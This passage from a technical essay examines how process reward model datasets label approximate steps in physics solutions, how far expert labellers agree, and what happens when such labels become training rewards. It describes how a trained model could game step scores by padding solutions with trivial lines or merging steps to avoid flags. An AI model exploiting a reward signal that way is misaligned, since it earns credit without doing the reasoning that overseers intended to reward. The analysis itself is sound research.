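The answer is right for a release from 10° but wrong for a release from 60°, where it should be 2.2 seconds. In the table, "rule" means that a label follows from the written rules, and "inferred" means that it depends on a guess about how someone would apply the rules or how the rollouts would go.

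| Rules | Step 2 at 10° | Step 2 at 60° | Steps 3 and 4 at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Neutral (inferred) | Negative (inferred) | No label (rule) |
| ProcessBench | Correct (inferred) | Wrong (rule) | No label (rule) |
| LSR-Ben | Correct (inferred) | Wrong (rule), kind unclear | No label (rule) |
| PhysElite | 0.5 (rule) | 0 (inferred) | Unclear |
| Sci-PRM | Correct (rule) | Wrong (inferred) | Wrong (inferred) |
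| PRISM-Physics | Credit (rule) | No credit (rule) | No credit (rule) |

ProcessBench and LSR-Ben leave out any solution that has a wrong answer but no marked error. The solution at 60° has a wrong answer, so annotators must mark an error for it to be included, and it first goes wrong at step 2. The Sci-PRM labels at 60° assume that the continuations keep the approximation. The PRISM-Physics row assumes that the reference solution for 10° is the usual textbook one and that the reference solution for 60° uses the exact period.

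All six sets of rules label the step differently at 10° and 60°, mostly because the labeller or program has the accepted answer or a reference solution. The rules differ more on the step at 10°, where the approximation is fine but the solver does not say that the angle is small. The same solution could therefore get four different labels in four training sets.

The rules would have more trouble with the clockmaker, because T₀ is wrong by 0.2% at 10° and the clockmaker needs the period far more accurately than that. A rollout label would catch the error if the answer key had enough digits. But PhysElite's judges accept numerical answers within 5%, and T₀ is that accurate for amplitudes up to about 51°.

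### Stating the range and the tolerance

The easiest way to make a label depend on the purpose is to state the purpose in the problem, as some PhysElite problems already do. In one, a charged particle moves in a magnetic field with a weak electric field added. The solver has to find how fast the particle's circular path drifts sideways, and approximations are allowed. The next part drops the assumption that the electric field is weak and requires a rigorous derivation. A labeller can therefore accept an approximation in the first part and reject it in the second, and the solver knows this in advance.

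The drift speed is exactly E/B in both parts, where E and B are the strengths of the two fields. So someone would have to look at the steps, not just the answer, to tell whether a solver had approximated in the second part.

Another PhysElite problem asks for the distance between a camera and a lamp to an accuracy of about 20%. The reference answer is 13 centimetres, and the reference solution accepts anything from 10 to 17. But the judges' general instruction is to allow an error of 5%, which would accept only about 12.4 to 13.7. Judges following it would reject an answer of 11 centimetres, even though that is accurate enough for the problem. They would need an instruction that a tolerance stated in the problem overrides the general one.

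PRISM-Physics uses a language model to rewrite each problem so that it defines every variable and, if the answer is an approximate number, states how many significant figures it needs. The model also turns exact decimals into fractions, so that 2.25 becomes 9/4, and leaves approximate values as decimals. HARDMath2 similarly required the students who wrote its problems to specify how many terms an expansion should keep. These rules make it possible to grade answers consistently.

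A tolerance on the answer doesn't directly give a tolerance for each step, because an error can shrink in later steps, as it does for the pendulum, or grow enormously, as it does when a solver subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The labeller has to follow the error through to the answer, or calculate the answer with and without the approximation.

The PRISM-Physics test could use a stated range and tolerance with little change to the program, though Zhao and colleagues have not tried this. With angles between 0 and 10° and a 1% tolerance on the force, F = mg sin θ and F = mgθ would match whenever the program solved for F. If the range were 0 to 60°, the difference would almost certainly exceed 1% in some trials, and the test would reject the match.

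### Judging a step by its premises

A labeller can also judge each step only against the earlier lines it relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* does this for mathematics, which is why it has a category for valid steps with false premises. The arrows in a PRISM-Physics graph record the same kind of dependence, but the program uses them to give credit and never checks whether one formula follows from another. Such a check might have caught the contradiction in the electric field problem.

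Labels of this kind would work well for Qwen's integration. The step would be valid because it follows from the expression before it, and only the wrong coefficient would be an error. For the pendulum, the solver would list "θ stays below 10°" and "an error of 1% in the force is acceptable" as premises. Step 2 then follows from them at any amplitude. At 60° the first premise is false, so the labeller marks it wrong and leaves steps 2, 3 and 4 valid. This keeps the information that the earliest-error rule discards.

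But a derivation can follow perfectly from its premises and still give a poor answer. A PhysElite problem about a seiche, the slow sloshing of water from one end of a lake to the other, tells the solver to treat the surface as flat and its tilt as small. From these premises the solver can derive a period of

T = πL/√(3gh),

where L is the length of the lake and h its depth. Experiments with water in containers gave periods about 15% longer, so the reference answer multiplies the formula by 1.15. For Lake Vättern in Sweden, which is 123 kilometres long and 50 metres deep on average, the derived formula gives 2.8 hours and the corrected one 3.2.

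A solver who stopped at the derived formula would have made no invalid step, and the false premise came from the problem. The answer would still be about 13% below the reference, outside the 5% tolerance. The labeller would need a second mark to record that the premises were not good enough for a real lake.

### Three marks instead of one

A second mark could record adequacy, or whether the error is small enough for the question. Two more would cover the remaining complaints about approximations by recording whether the solver stated the assumption and whether the solver had grounds for it, such as an error bound or an accepted fact about the field. The table applies these three marks to the small-angle step.

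| Problem and solution | Stated | Licensed | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, two figures; small angles not mentioned | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60°, two figures; "assuming small angles" | Yes | No | No |
| 40°, within 5%; T₀ written down out of habit | No | No | Yes |
| Clock at 10°; "assuming small angles" | Yes | Yes | No |

A single mark for each solution leaves out most of this information. The first solution needs one more phrase, and the second needs a different method. The third reaches a good answer by luck. The clock's licence is debatable, but a labeller who would deny it can record that separately, so readers can see what the disagreement is about.

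None of these datasets records the three marks separately. *Sci-PRM* comes close with its three questions about tools but then merges them, and PhysElite's half mark covers missing conditions, slips and unfinished work alike. LSR-Ben may be the easiest to convert, because its annotators already wrote down why each step was wrong. Someone could sort those notes into unstated, unlicensed and inadequate assumptions without labelling the solutions again. But the notes cover only steps the annotators marked wrong, so they wouldn't show which acceptable approximations were unstated.

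The three marks would also take different amounts of effort to assign. A language model could probably check whether an assumption appears in the text. A program can check adequacy when it can solve the problem without the approximation, as it can for a pendulum. The adequacy mark would have to stay blank for a problem with no exact answer to compare against, such as the spin glass in 1975. Checking whether the step has a licence takes the most work, because the labeller has to know the field.

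### Rubrics written for one problem

A rubric lists what a good solution to a specific problem should contain and how many marks each item is worth. The person who writes it knows what the question is for, so the rubric can include items that would make no sense as general rules. For the 60° pendulum, an expert could give one mark for the equation of motion, one for noticing that 60° is too large for the usual formula, and one for a period of 2.2 seconds. In the clock problem, the second mark could be for estimating how much time the clock loses in a day.

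Several groups have tried some form of rubric, including Fan and colleagues, who gave partial credit on HARDMath. A PRISM-Physics graph is in effect a rubric that a language model extracts from a worked solution, and its scores agreed with experts better than the two alternatives. But the model is only allowed to copy formulas from the solution, so the rubric has no item for justifying an approximation unless the textbook wrote the justification as a formula. The model can also copy a mistake from the solution or introduce one, as the electric field problem shows.

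He et al. used a rubric with nine dimensions to compare whole papers by several AI research systems. They argue that a reviewer of a theoretical result should check its correctness and also ask how tight its bounds are and whether it assumes more than it needs. ReasFlow got the highest overall scores, and the judge model Gemini 3 Pro consistently gave it full marks. When papers all get full marks, the scores can't show which had looser bounds or less necessary assumptions.

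The main drawback of rubrics is that an expert has to write one for each problem, and the rubric may not fit a solver who takes another route. A solver might find the period at 60° from a series, from a numerical integral or by simulating the swing, and each method has its own approximations. Xu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by having judges grade the solver's derivation rather than its resemblance to the reference. The judges then have to decide which approximations are acceptable for each route without an expert's guidance.

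## How far do experts agree on which step is wrong?

All these labelling rules require some judgement, so two competent people can mark different steps wrong in the same derivation. Most groups that build datasets therefore have several people label the same solution and publish how often they agreed. The published figures range from under 50% to 95%, but much of that range comes from differences in what each group counted and when.

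### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two labellers label the same way. It can look high when nearly every step is fine. Suppose two physicists independently label the same 100 steps. Each marks ten steps wrong, but only four of these are the same, so they disagree on 12 steps and agree on 88. Yet they agree on only four of the 16 steps that at least one of them marked wrong.

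Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by luck. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each labeller kept the same proportions of labels but handed them out at random. Two labellers who each mark 10% of steps wrong would agree by luck on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. So kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. It works for any number of labellers, even if some of them skip items. It can also count 0 versus 1 as a larger disagreement than 0.5 versus 1, which suits datasets that give half marks. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

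| Two labellers, 100 steps, 12 disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each marks 10 steps wrong | 88% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Each marks 50 steps wrong | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two pairs disagree equally often, but the first pair could have done nearly as well by guessing.

### Labels given independently

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. If the three disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer. If no three out of five experts agreed, as in a 2–2–1 split, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions for this reason.

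The table shows how often the first three experts were unanimous on the solutions that were kept.

| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (hardest) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three experts can't have been unanimous on any solution that was discarded for lack of agreement. If we include those solutions, the three were unanimous on only about 46% of all the solutions they read.

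Experts find it harder to agree on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because a flawed solution with nine steps has nine places to put the mistake, while a sound solution has only one right label, "no error". Experts may also agree about what went wrong but mark different steps. For example, when a solver replaces cos θ with 1 and then subtracts the result from 1, one expert may mark the replacement and another the subtraction.

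Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, tried to make labelling easier by splitting it into two tasks. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains language models' answers to general-knowledge questions, including Fermi estimates. Labellers checked each factual claim against Wikipedia passages and separately judged whether each logical step followed from earlier ones, assuming that all the facts were right. If an answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more, the conclusion counts as correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

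Five annotators from a trained pool of 13 labelled each step. Alpha was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, which is modest given that the task had already removed one source of confusion. But annotators accepted about 85% of the logical steps, and at that rate an alpha of 0.46 means two annotators gave the same label about 86% of the time.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models insert errors into sound medical reasoning, such as using an adult dose for a child or skipping an allergy check. Two physicians from leading Chinese hospitals separately reviewed which steps were wrong in 1,000 of the resulting cases. They agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

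Both physicians, however, saw the original reasoning, the altered version and the labels that the software proposed. If a physician accepted the proposed labels, they counted as the physician's own. Two physicians who each glanced at the same proposal and approved it would have agreed perfectly, so the 84.7% figure may overstate how often they would have agreed unaided.

### Labels given after discussion, and agreement on scores

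In LSR-Ben's physics section, all three annotators agreed on 87.2% of solutions, a much higher figure than any for flawed solutions in ProcessBench, but Sun and colleagues measured agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. When the three disagreed about the first wrong step, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could either change their label or write a rebuttal. If they still disagreed, they read the rebuttals and decided again. Sun and colleagues then discarded about 15% of solutions, either because all three annotators still differed or because the answer was wrong but no error was marked.

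Even after two rounds of discussion, physics annotators were unanimous on only 79.9% of flawed solutions, compared with 93.4% of sound ones. In biology the figure for flawed solutions was 69.6%. The paper's combined figure of 76.4% for all nine subjects can't be right, because the nine separate figures average about 81% and the subjects are almost equal in size.

The highest figure comes from PhysElite. Xu and colleagues had a second expert independently grade 400 solutions to olympiad physics problems, and they report an agreement of 0.95 between the two experts, without saying which statistic this is. For pairs of judge models, the figure was between 0.81 and 0.87. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average score differed from the human score by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics.

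If the 0.95 refers to scores for whole solutions, it is weak evidence that experts agree on individual steps. Suppose one expert marks the four steps of a solution 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and another marks them 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Both sets of marks average 0.625, yet the experts agree on only the first step.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The table shows why it would be a mistake to conclude that physics experts agree most, doctors next and mathematicians least.

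| Dataset | What had to match | Conditions | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, hardest subset | First wrong step, three experts | Independent; disputed solutions already removed | 47.8% (flawed), 80.1% (sound) |
| REVEAL, logical steps | Right or wrong, each step | Independent; disputed answers included | Alpha 0.46 |
| MedPRMBench | Right or wrong, each step | Independent, but with proposed labels in view | 84.7%, kappa 0.69 |
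| LSR-Ben, physics | First wrong step, three annotators | After discussion; disputed solutions already removed | 87.2% |
| PhysElite | Apparently the score of a solution | Independent | 0.95, statistic not named |

The share of steps marked wrong can by itself reverse which dataset has the higher agreement after correcting for chance. REVEAL and MedPRMBench have about the same raw agreement, at roughly 86% and 84.7%, but REVEAL's alpha is far below MedPRMBench's kappa. This is because MedPRMBench's physicians marked close to half the steps wrong, so chance accounts for less of their agreement. If they had marked only 15% of steps wrong and agreed just as often, their kappa would have been about 0.40.

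The rate of agreement on individual steps is also higher than the rate of agreement on whole solutions. The medical solutions in the double-labelled set had about 5.8 steps each. If disagreements fell at random, two physicians who agree on 84.7% of steps would agree on every step of a solution only about 38% of the time. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult solutions, which would make the true figure higher, but still well below 84.7%.

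The agreement rate also depends on how many labellers are compared. When three people choose between two labels and are unanimous on 73% of items, two of them agree on 82% on average.

Experts agree less on flawed solutions than on sound ones in both ProcessBench and LSR-Ben, and in ProcessBench they also agree less as the problems get harder. These two comparisons are valid because they are made within each study rather than between studies.

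### What happens to the disputed cases

The discarded solutions may be the most valuable part of these datasets for studying approximation. If a solution replaces sin θ with θ, for example, two experts might mark the replacement as wrong, two might mark the later line that uses the result, and one might accept the whole solution because the error is small. ProcessBench's rule would discard a solution with this 2–2–1 split.

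As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of solutions depend on a debatable approximation, and experts fail to agree on 60% of these but only 25% of the rest. Discarding the solutions without agreement would remove 28.5% of the total, close to ProcessBench's rate. Solutions that depend on a debatable approximation would make up only 5.6% of the remainder, and these would be the clearest cases. A model could therefore score very well on the benchmark without being able to judge approximations.

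MedPRMBench has an additional filter that could have a similar effect. When a physician corrected a label, the correction stood only if at least two of three language models supported it. Otherwise the case was dropped, which removed 1,600 of 14,982 cases. So in the remaining cases, the physicians and the models did not seriously disagree.

REVEAL is more useful here because Jacovi and colleagues published the disputed answers separately. They set aside 18% of answers, each with at least one step that no three of the five annotators labelled the same way. They then sorted the disputed steps by the apparent cause of the disagreement, allowing more than one cause per step.

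Approximation accounts for at most a quarter of the 199 disputed factual steps. In 13% of them, the step rounded a number from the source without a word like "about". In another 10%, it picked one value from a range, and annotators disagreed about whether the value was representative. In 1.5%, they disagreed about how strictly to judge a number that did have a word like "about". For example, one step gave the world's population as "around" 7.5 billion and the source had 7.55 billion, a difference of 0.7%.

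The 52 disputed logical steps are less informative. The most common cause of disagreement, at 42%, was a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify. In 29%, an earlier step was invalid, which may have made it hard for annotators to judge the later one separately. The earliest-error rule is meant to avoid this problem. The main dataset probably contains many more close calls, because REVEAL's rule keeps steps on which five annotators split 3–2 between "correct" and "incorrect".

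None of this measures disagreement about approximations in a derivation, because the annotators were deciding whether a passage supported a rounded number, not whether a solver was justified in dropping a term. No published study appears to isolate how far experts agree on approximate steps. A fairly simple study could give physicists the same pendulum solution with different amplitudes and required precisions, and ask for a label and a reason each time. The exact error is known in every case, so any disagreement couldn't come from uncertainty about its size.

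### Slips, gaps in knowledge and different standards

When two experts disagree about which step is wrong, one of them may have been careless or may not have known something, or they may have different ideas of what a step must do. More careful checking helps only when the cause is carelessness.

Jacovi and colleagues seem to have made a mistake themselves when they rechecked 40 steps for which annotators had found no support. They marked one of them false, a claim that the oceans hold 1.3 × 10²¹ litres. They commented that the true volume is much more than 1.3 × 10¹² litres, apparently having misread the exponent 21 as 12. The step was right, because the oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres and a cubic kilometre is 10¹² litres.

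ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training, but they still hesitated over labels when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions. Sun and colleagues instead let annotators skip a problem if they felt they didn't know enough. In REVEAL, 13% of the disputed factual steps needed specialized knowledge that only some annotators had, such as the rules of a sport.

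The best evidence of different standards comes from research mathematicians. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 of them whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. The argument was meant to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x, up to a constant. It starts from the usual rule for integrating a power,

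∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c,

which holds for every k except −1. It then lets k approach −1. The left side becomes the integral of 1/x, and the fraction on the right approaches ln x. For x = 2 and k = −0.99, the fraction is 0.6956, while ln 2 is 0.6931.

The argument assumes, without proving it, that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This is true here but not in general. About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument and the rest rejected it, so two picked at random would agree only about 60% of the time. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did.

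Carelessness can't explain most of this disagreement. Inglis and colleagues told the mathematicians who had accepted the proof about an objection that others had raised, and most stood by their verdict. They understood the objection but didn't think it was serious enough to reject the proof. The disputed step is much like one in the replica method, where physicists swap two limits without proof, so we might expect similar disagreements about derivations in physics.

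Physics teachers disagree about how much a solution has to show. In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed university instructors as they graded the same student solutions to a problem about an 18-newton stone whirled in a vertical circle on a 65-centimetre string. The stone is released when it is moving straight up, and rises to 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. The student must find the pull on the string at that lowest point.

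A student could get this right by making two mistakes. They might measure the 23 metres from the point of release, which makes the release speed too high, and then assume that the stone had the same speed at the bottom, when it was moving faster there. The mistakes cancel exactly, giving the correct answer of 1,292 newtons. If the student corrected only one of them, the answer would be off by about 2.8%.

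The solutions the instructors graded included a detailed one with two mistakes that cancelled out and one that reached the right answer in a few lines, without showing any reasoning. The instructors said they wanted to see students' reasoning, but they were reluctant to take marks off a solution that might be right, and they tended to assume correct reasoning when a student hadn't shown any. Henderson and colleagues describe this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. Some graders expect the student to show understanding, while others take off marks only if they can point to a mistake.

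The PhysElite dispute over the entropy of two touching balls was of the same kind, though between a model and an expert. GPT-5.2 took off half a mark because the solver hadn't described a reversible path. But entropy depends only on the state a body is in, so the change is the same however the heat flowed, and the expert saw no need to spell this out. They disagreed only about how much a solver has to write down, which physics can't settle.

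A detailed mark scheme can settle such questions in advance. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, graded university-level solutions with a rule that a correct value reached through flawed steps earns nothing. Under that rule, the student with two cancelling mistakes would get no credit for the final answer. Language models graded much less reliably without the mark scheme. Even with it, they had trouble deciding how much credit to give flawed or incomplete reasoning.

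Discussion also helps distinguish the three causes. A labeller who has made a slip will usually admit it once someone points it out, and one who lacked a fact can look it up. Two labellers with different standards can understand each other's reasons and still disagree. After two rounds of discussion, LSR-Ben's annotators remained split 2–1 on 12.8% of the physics solutions that were kept. Many of these splits probably reflect different standards, though some annotators may just have been stubborn, and others may have given in without being convinced. Sun and colleagues report agreement only after the final round. Comparing the labels before and after each round would show how much of the original disagreement came from carelessness.

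### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't show that a label is right, especially when all the labellers have the same reference solution. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks. A team of physicists, mostly at Yale, examined answers that had been marked wrong and decided whether the fault lay with the model, the grader, or the question and its reference answer.

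Three of the benchmarks draw on public exercises and examinations or are of similar difficulty. On these three, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 failures to the grader or the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Question or reference at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Many of the grader's mistakes were trivial. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, and the solver must find the rope's tension in terms of each ball's weight, P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). This equals the reference answer, √6P/18, but PHYBench's program gave the model no credit.

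Other failures came from questions that left out necessary information. In a problem from CritPt, one of the other three benchmarks, the energy of a magnetic system depended on which of two common conventions the author meant, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The physicists fixed the question by stating the convention.

Ansari and colleagues audited final answers rather than steps. For the three benchmarks in the table, they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. A strong model is most likely to fail every attempt when the reference answer is wrong, so the figure of 148 out of 152 doesn't apply to wrong marks in general.

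The audit still matters for step labels, because labellers often work from the same kind of reference. At least 26 of the 100 PRISM-Physics questions in the study had a faulty statement or reference answer. PRISM-Physics also grades steps against worked solutions, so a mistake in a solution can make a correct formula look wrong. Human labellers who trust a faulty reference would all make the same mistake, which would raise their agreement.

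Some of the failures that were the model's fault would be a good test for step labellers. In one, a projectile explodes in flight and the solver must say where the pieces land. GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the centre of mass staying on its original path. But the pieces can land at different times, so their landing positions don't give the centre of mass at any one moment. The principle is sound and the algebra may be too, so a labeller has to notice that a condition for using the principle isn't met.

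### Keeping every label

The usual way to resolve disagreement is a majority vote, which works well for slips. If each of five labellers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

A vote works badly when the labellers have different standards. Suppose a quarter of all mathematicians would accept the proof about the integral of 1/x. A panel of five picked at random would then accept it by majority vote about one time in ten. If half of the applied mathematicians would accept it, a panel drawn only from them would be as likely to accept it as to reject it. The result depends on who was recruited, and the published label doesn't record that.

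The alternative is to publish every label. REVEAL includes all five labels for each step, with a written reason for each label and an anonymous code for each annotator. Users can then tell a 3–2 split from a unanimous verdict, check whether one annotator is stricter than the rest, or drop annotators whose standard doesn't suit their purpose. For example, a university that wants students to state their assumptions could keep the strict labels, while an engineering firm that cares only about the size of the error could ignore them.

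But raw labels are easy to misuse. If three out of five annotators accept a step, a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the step has a 60% chance of being correct. The two who objected may have been careless, or they may have been the only ones who knew the relevant physics. The score is the same in both cases, so the annotators' reasons are more informative than the count.

Marking the reasons separately can also remove some disagreements. Suppose five physicists label the small-angle step for a pendulum released from 10°, where the period is needed to two significant figures. Three mark it correct, and two mark it wrong because the solver never mentioned that the angle was small. If they had marked separately whether the assumption was stated, licensed and adequate, all five might have given the same three marks. In that case, they disagreed only about how to combine those marks into one label. Separate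 marks won't remove every dispute, because the mathematicians who disagreed about the proof would probably also disagree about whether the step was licensed.

The main obstacle to collecting five annotations per step is the time they take. Each annotation in REVEAL took five to ten minutes per step, so five took 25 to 50 minutes. At that rate, labelling 100,000 steps would take between 42,000 and 83,000 hours. A faster approach is to bring in extra experts only when the first few disagree, as ProcessBench does. ProcessBench discards the solutions that remain disputed, but this approach would publish them with each expert's reasons.

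## What happens when these labels are used as rewards?

Training makes rewarded steps more common and penalized steps rarer, so a wrong label used as a reward changes the model itself, while one in a benchmark only makes the model's score less accurate. If labellers often reject sound approximations, a model trained on their labels may learn to avoid approximating, or to approximate without saying so.

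### From labels to scores

Xiong and colleagues describe the usual designs for turning a language model into a PRM. In the simplest one, developers replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a probability p that the step is correct. In another, the model predicts a plus or minus sign as its next word. Either way, training reduces

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Suppose the training data contain many steps that the PRM can't tell apart, and labellers passed 60% of them. The average loss is then lowest at p = 0.6. So if labellers were split over steps like the small-angle one, the PRM will give such steps a middling score, even though every label it learned from was 0 or 1.

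A newer kind of PRM writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched a rollout label. For one small model, 70.2% of steps were labeled correct, so the PRM could score well by nearly always giving the verdict "correct". Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded steps labeled correct until the two labels were equally common. As a result, a PRM that learned the balanced data perfectly would give a step only a 50% chance of being correct when its chance in real solutions is 70%.

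To grade a whole solution, developers must combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao and colleagues) adds up the scores and subtracts a fixed amount λ for every step to discourage long solutions.

These rules can rank the same solutions differently. In the table, solution A is a four-step pendulum calculation. Its steps score 0.98, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99, and the 0.60 is for the small-angle step. Solution B has ten steps that each score 0.93. Solution C is A plus six trivial lines, such as "the length is one metre", that each score 0.99.

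| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four steps, one doubtful | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 3.54 |
| B: ten fairly good steps | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 9.30 |
| C: A with padding | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 9.48 |

The product ranks A first, the minimum ranks B first, and the mean and the plain sum both rank C first, although C only adds padding to A. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, every added line that scores above λ raises the total, so λ would have to be 0.99 to stop this padding from raising the score. Under the minimum, one doubtful approximation sets the score for the whole solution, however good the rest is.

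### The cost of strictness

Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent. A sound 13-step solution then has a probability of 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, of receiving no flags. The table shows how this probability varies with the false-flag rate and solution length.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 5 steps | 13 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 88% | 61% |
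| 5% | 77% | 51% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 25% | 0.5% |

To pass 90% of sound 13-step solutions, the PRM would have to keep its false flags to about 0.8% of steps.

These mistakes do less harm when a PRM only chooses among finished solutions. If eight of the candidates are sound, the chance that at least one is unflagged is 99.7%. In training, every sound solution the PRM flags penalizes the model for sound reasoning.

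A model can also respond to false flags by writing fewer, longer steps. If the PRM flags long steps no more often than short ones, merging the same 13-step derivation into five steps raises its chance of passing from 51% to 77% but makes it harder to check.

It also matters which steps the PRM wrongly flags. Suppose that a 13-step solution contains one approximation, which the PRM flags 40% of the time, and that it flags each of the other steps 1% of the time. The solution passes 53% of the time, much as before. But while random false flags tend to average out over thousands of problems and mostly slow training down, false flags that keep falling on approximations teach the model that approximating is a mistake.

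### Rewards for luck

Rollout labels have the opposite fault, because they credit any step that still leads to the accepted answer. Under the common rule that one successful continuation is enough, a wrong step passes if the model recovers from it even once, so sampling more continuations makes the label more lenient. If 10% of continuations recover, the wrong step passes 57% of the time with eight continuations, 81% with 16, and almost always with 64.

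A continuation can recover by correcting the mistake or by making another that cancels it. The two mistakes that the student in the previous section made about a whirled stone cancelled exactly. Suppose the answer key allows an error of 1%. After the first mistake, a continuation that is otherwise correct is 2.8% off and fails. After the second mistake, nearly every continuation succeeds.

Labels based on progress make the second mistake look even better. One rule that Xiong and colleagues tested divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and passes the step if the ratio exceeds a threshold. If the success rate falls from 80% to 5% at the student's first mistake and rises to 100% at the second, the ratios are 0.06 and 20. The rule correctly fails the first mistake but gives the second the highest ratio in the solution.

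Adding up progress over a whole solution does not help to detect luck either. If each step's reward is the change in the success rate, the intermediate rates cancel, and the total is the final result (1 or 0) minus the success rate at the start. This is an outcome reward with a constant subtracted. Progress scores can help a model learn which steps mattered, but a lucky solution gets the same total reward as a sound one.

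### Judging steps outside mathematics

For LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues tested 13 PRMs and 11 general language models on finding the first error in a solution. Each score below is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

| Model | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 33.6 |
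| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 24.4 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 52.7 | 43.7 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 61.6 |

All 24 models scored lower in every science than in mathematics. All but two of the PRMs had trained only on mathematics. One of those two, VersaPRM, was the best PRM in biology but not in physics or chemistry. The language models in the table had extended reasoning turned off, and turning it on raised GPT-5.5's physics score to 67.2 and Gemini's to 69.2.

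Part of the gap comes from length, because solutions average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench. A PRM that wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps in both would pass 69% of sound solutions at the shorter length and 50% at the longer. So the scores somewhat exaggerate how much worse these models are at judging a single scientific step.

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that language models tend to flag too much and PRMs too little holds only when the two groups are compared with each other. On faulty solutions, the four best PRMs flagged a sound step before the first wrong one 22.7% of the time and missed the first wrong step 52.7% of the time. For the four best language models, the figures were 28.6% and 26.6%. Both groups were generally less accurate on faulty solutions than on sound ones, so overlooking errors was the more common problem overall. GPT-5.5 was an exception, flagging too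 early 41.7% of the time and missing the first wrong step 18.1% of the time.

The early flags also suggest that a 5% false-flag rate is realistic. If about six sound steps came before the first error, the PRMs wrongly flagged roughly 4% of sound steps on average, and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged roughly 9%.

PRMs did worst on knowledge-based errors, missing 67.2% of them. Many approximations used outside the range where they are valid would fall into this category, since a labeller has to know the range to see the mistake. A PRM can therefore score good approximations too low and bad ones too high.

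### Failed attempts that teach something

Qiu and colleagues found a related problem in data analysis, where a model writes code, runs it and uses the output to choose its next step. In one example, the model's code returned an error because it referred to a column called "dataset" that the file didn't have. The error did little harm and showed that the model needed to check the file's actual structure. When the researchers collected steps like this from solutions with correct answers, general PRMs often gave the steps low scores.

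Dominant balance also depends on failed attempts, since a solver may drop the wrong term before finding the right one to drop. A PRM that penalizes the first attempt is penalizing the solver for following the method.

The PRMs also missed errors that produced no warning. In one case, a model wrote that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, and the program saved the image without a warning. The PRM marked the step correct, although the zone was missing from the image.

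Qiu and colleagues then had a large model write several solutions to each question in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and used different methods to choose one. Their PRM, DataPRM, can run code to check a step and gives half a mark for a mistake that the solver can still correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method of choosing | From 4 solutions | From 8 | From 16 |
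|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
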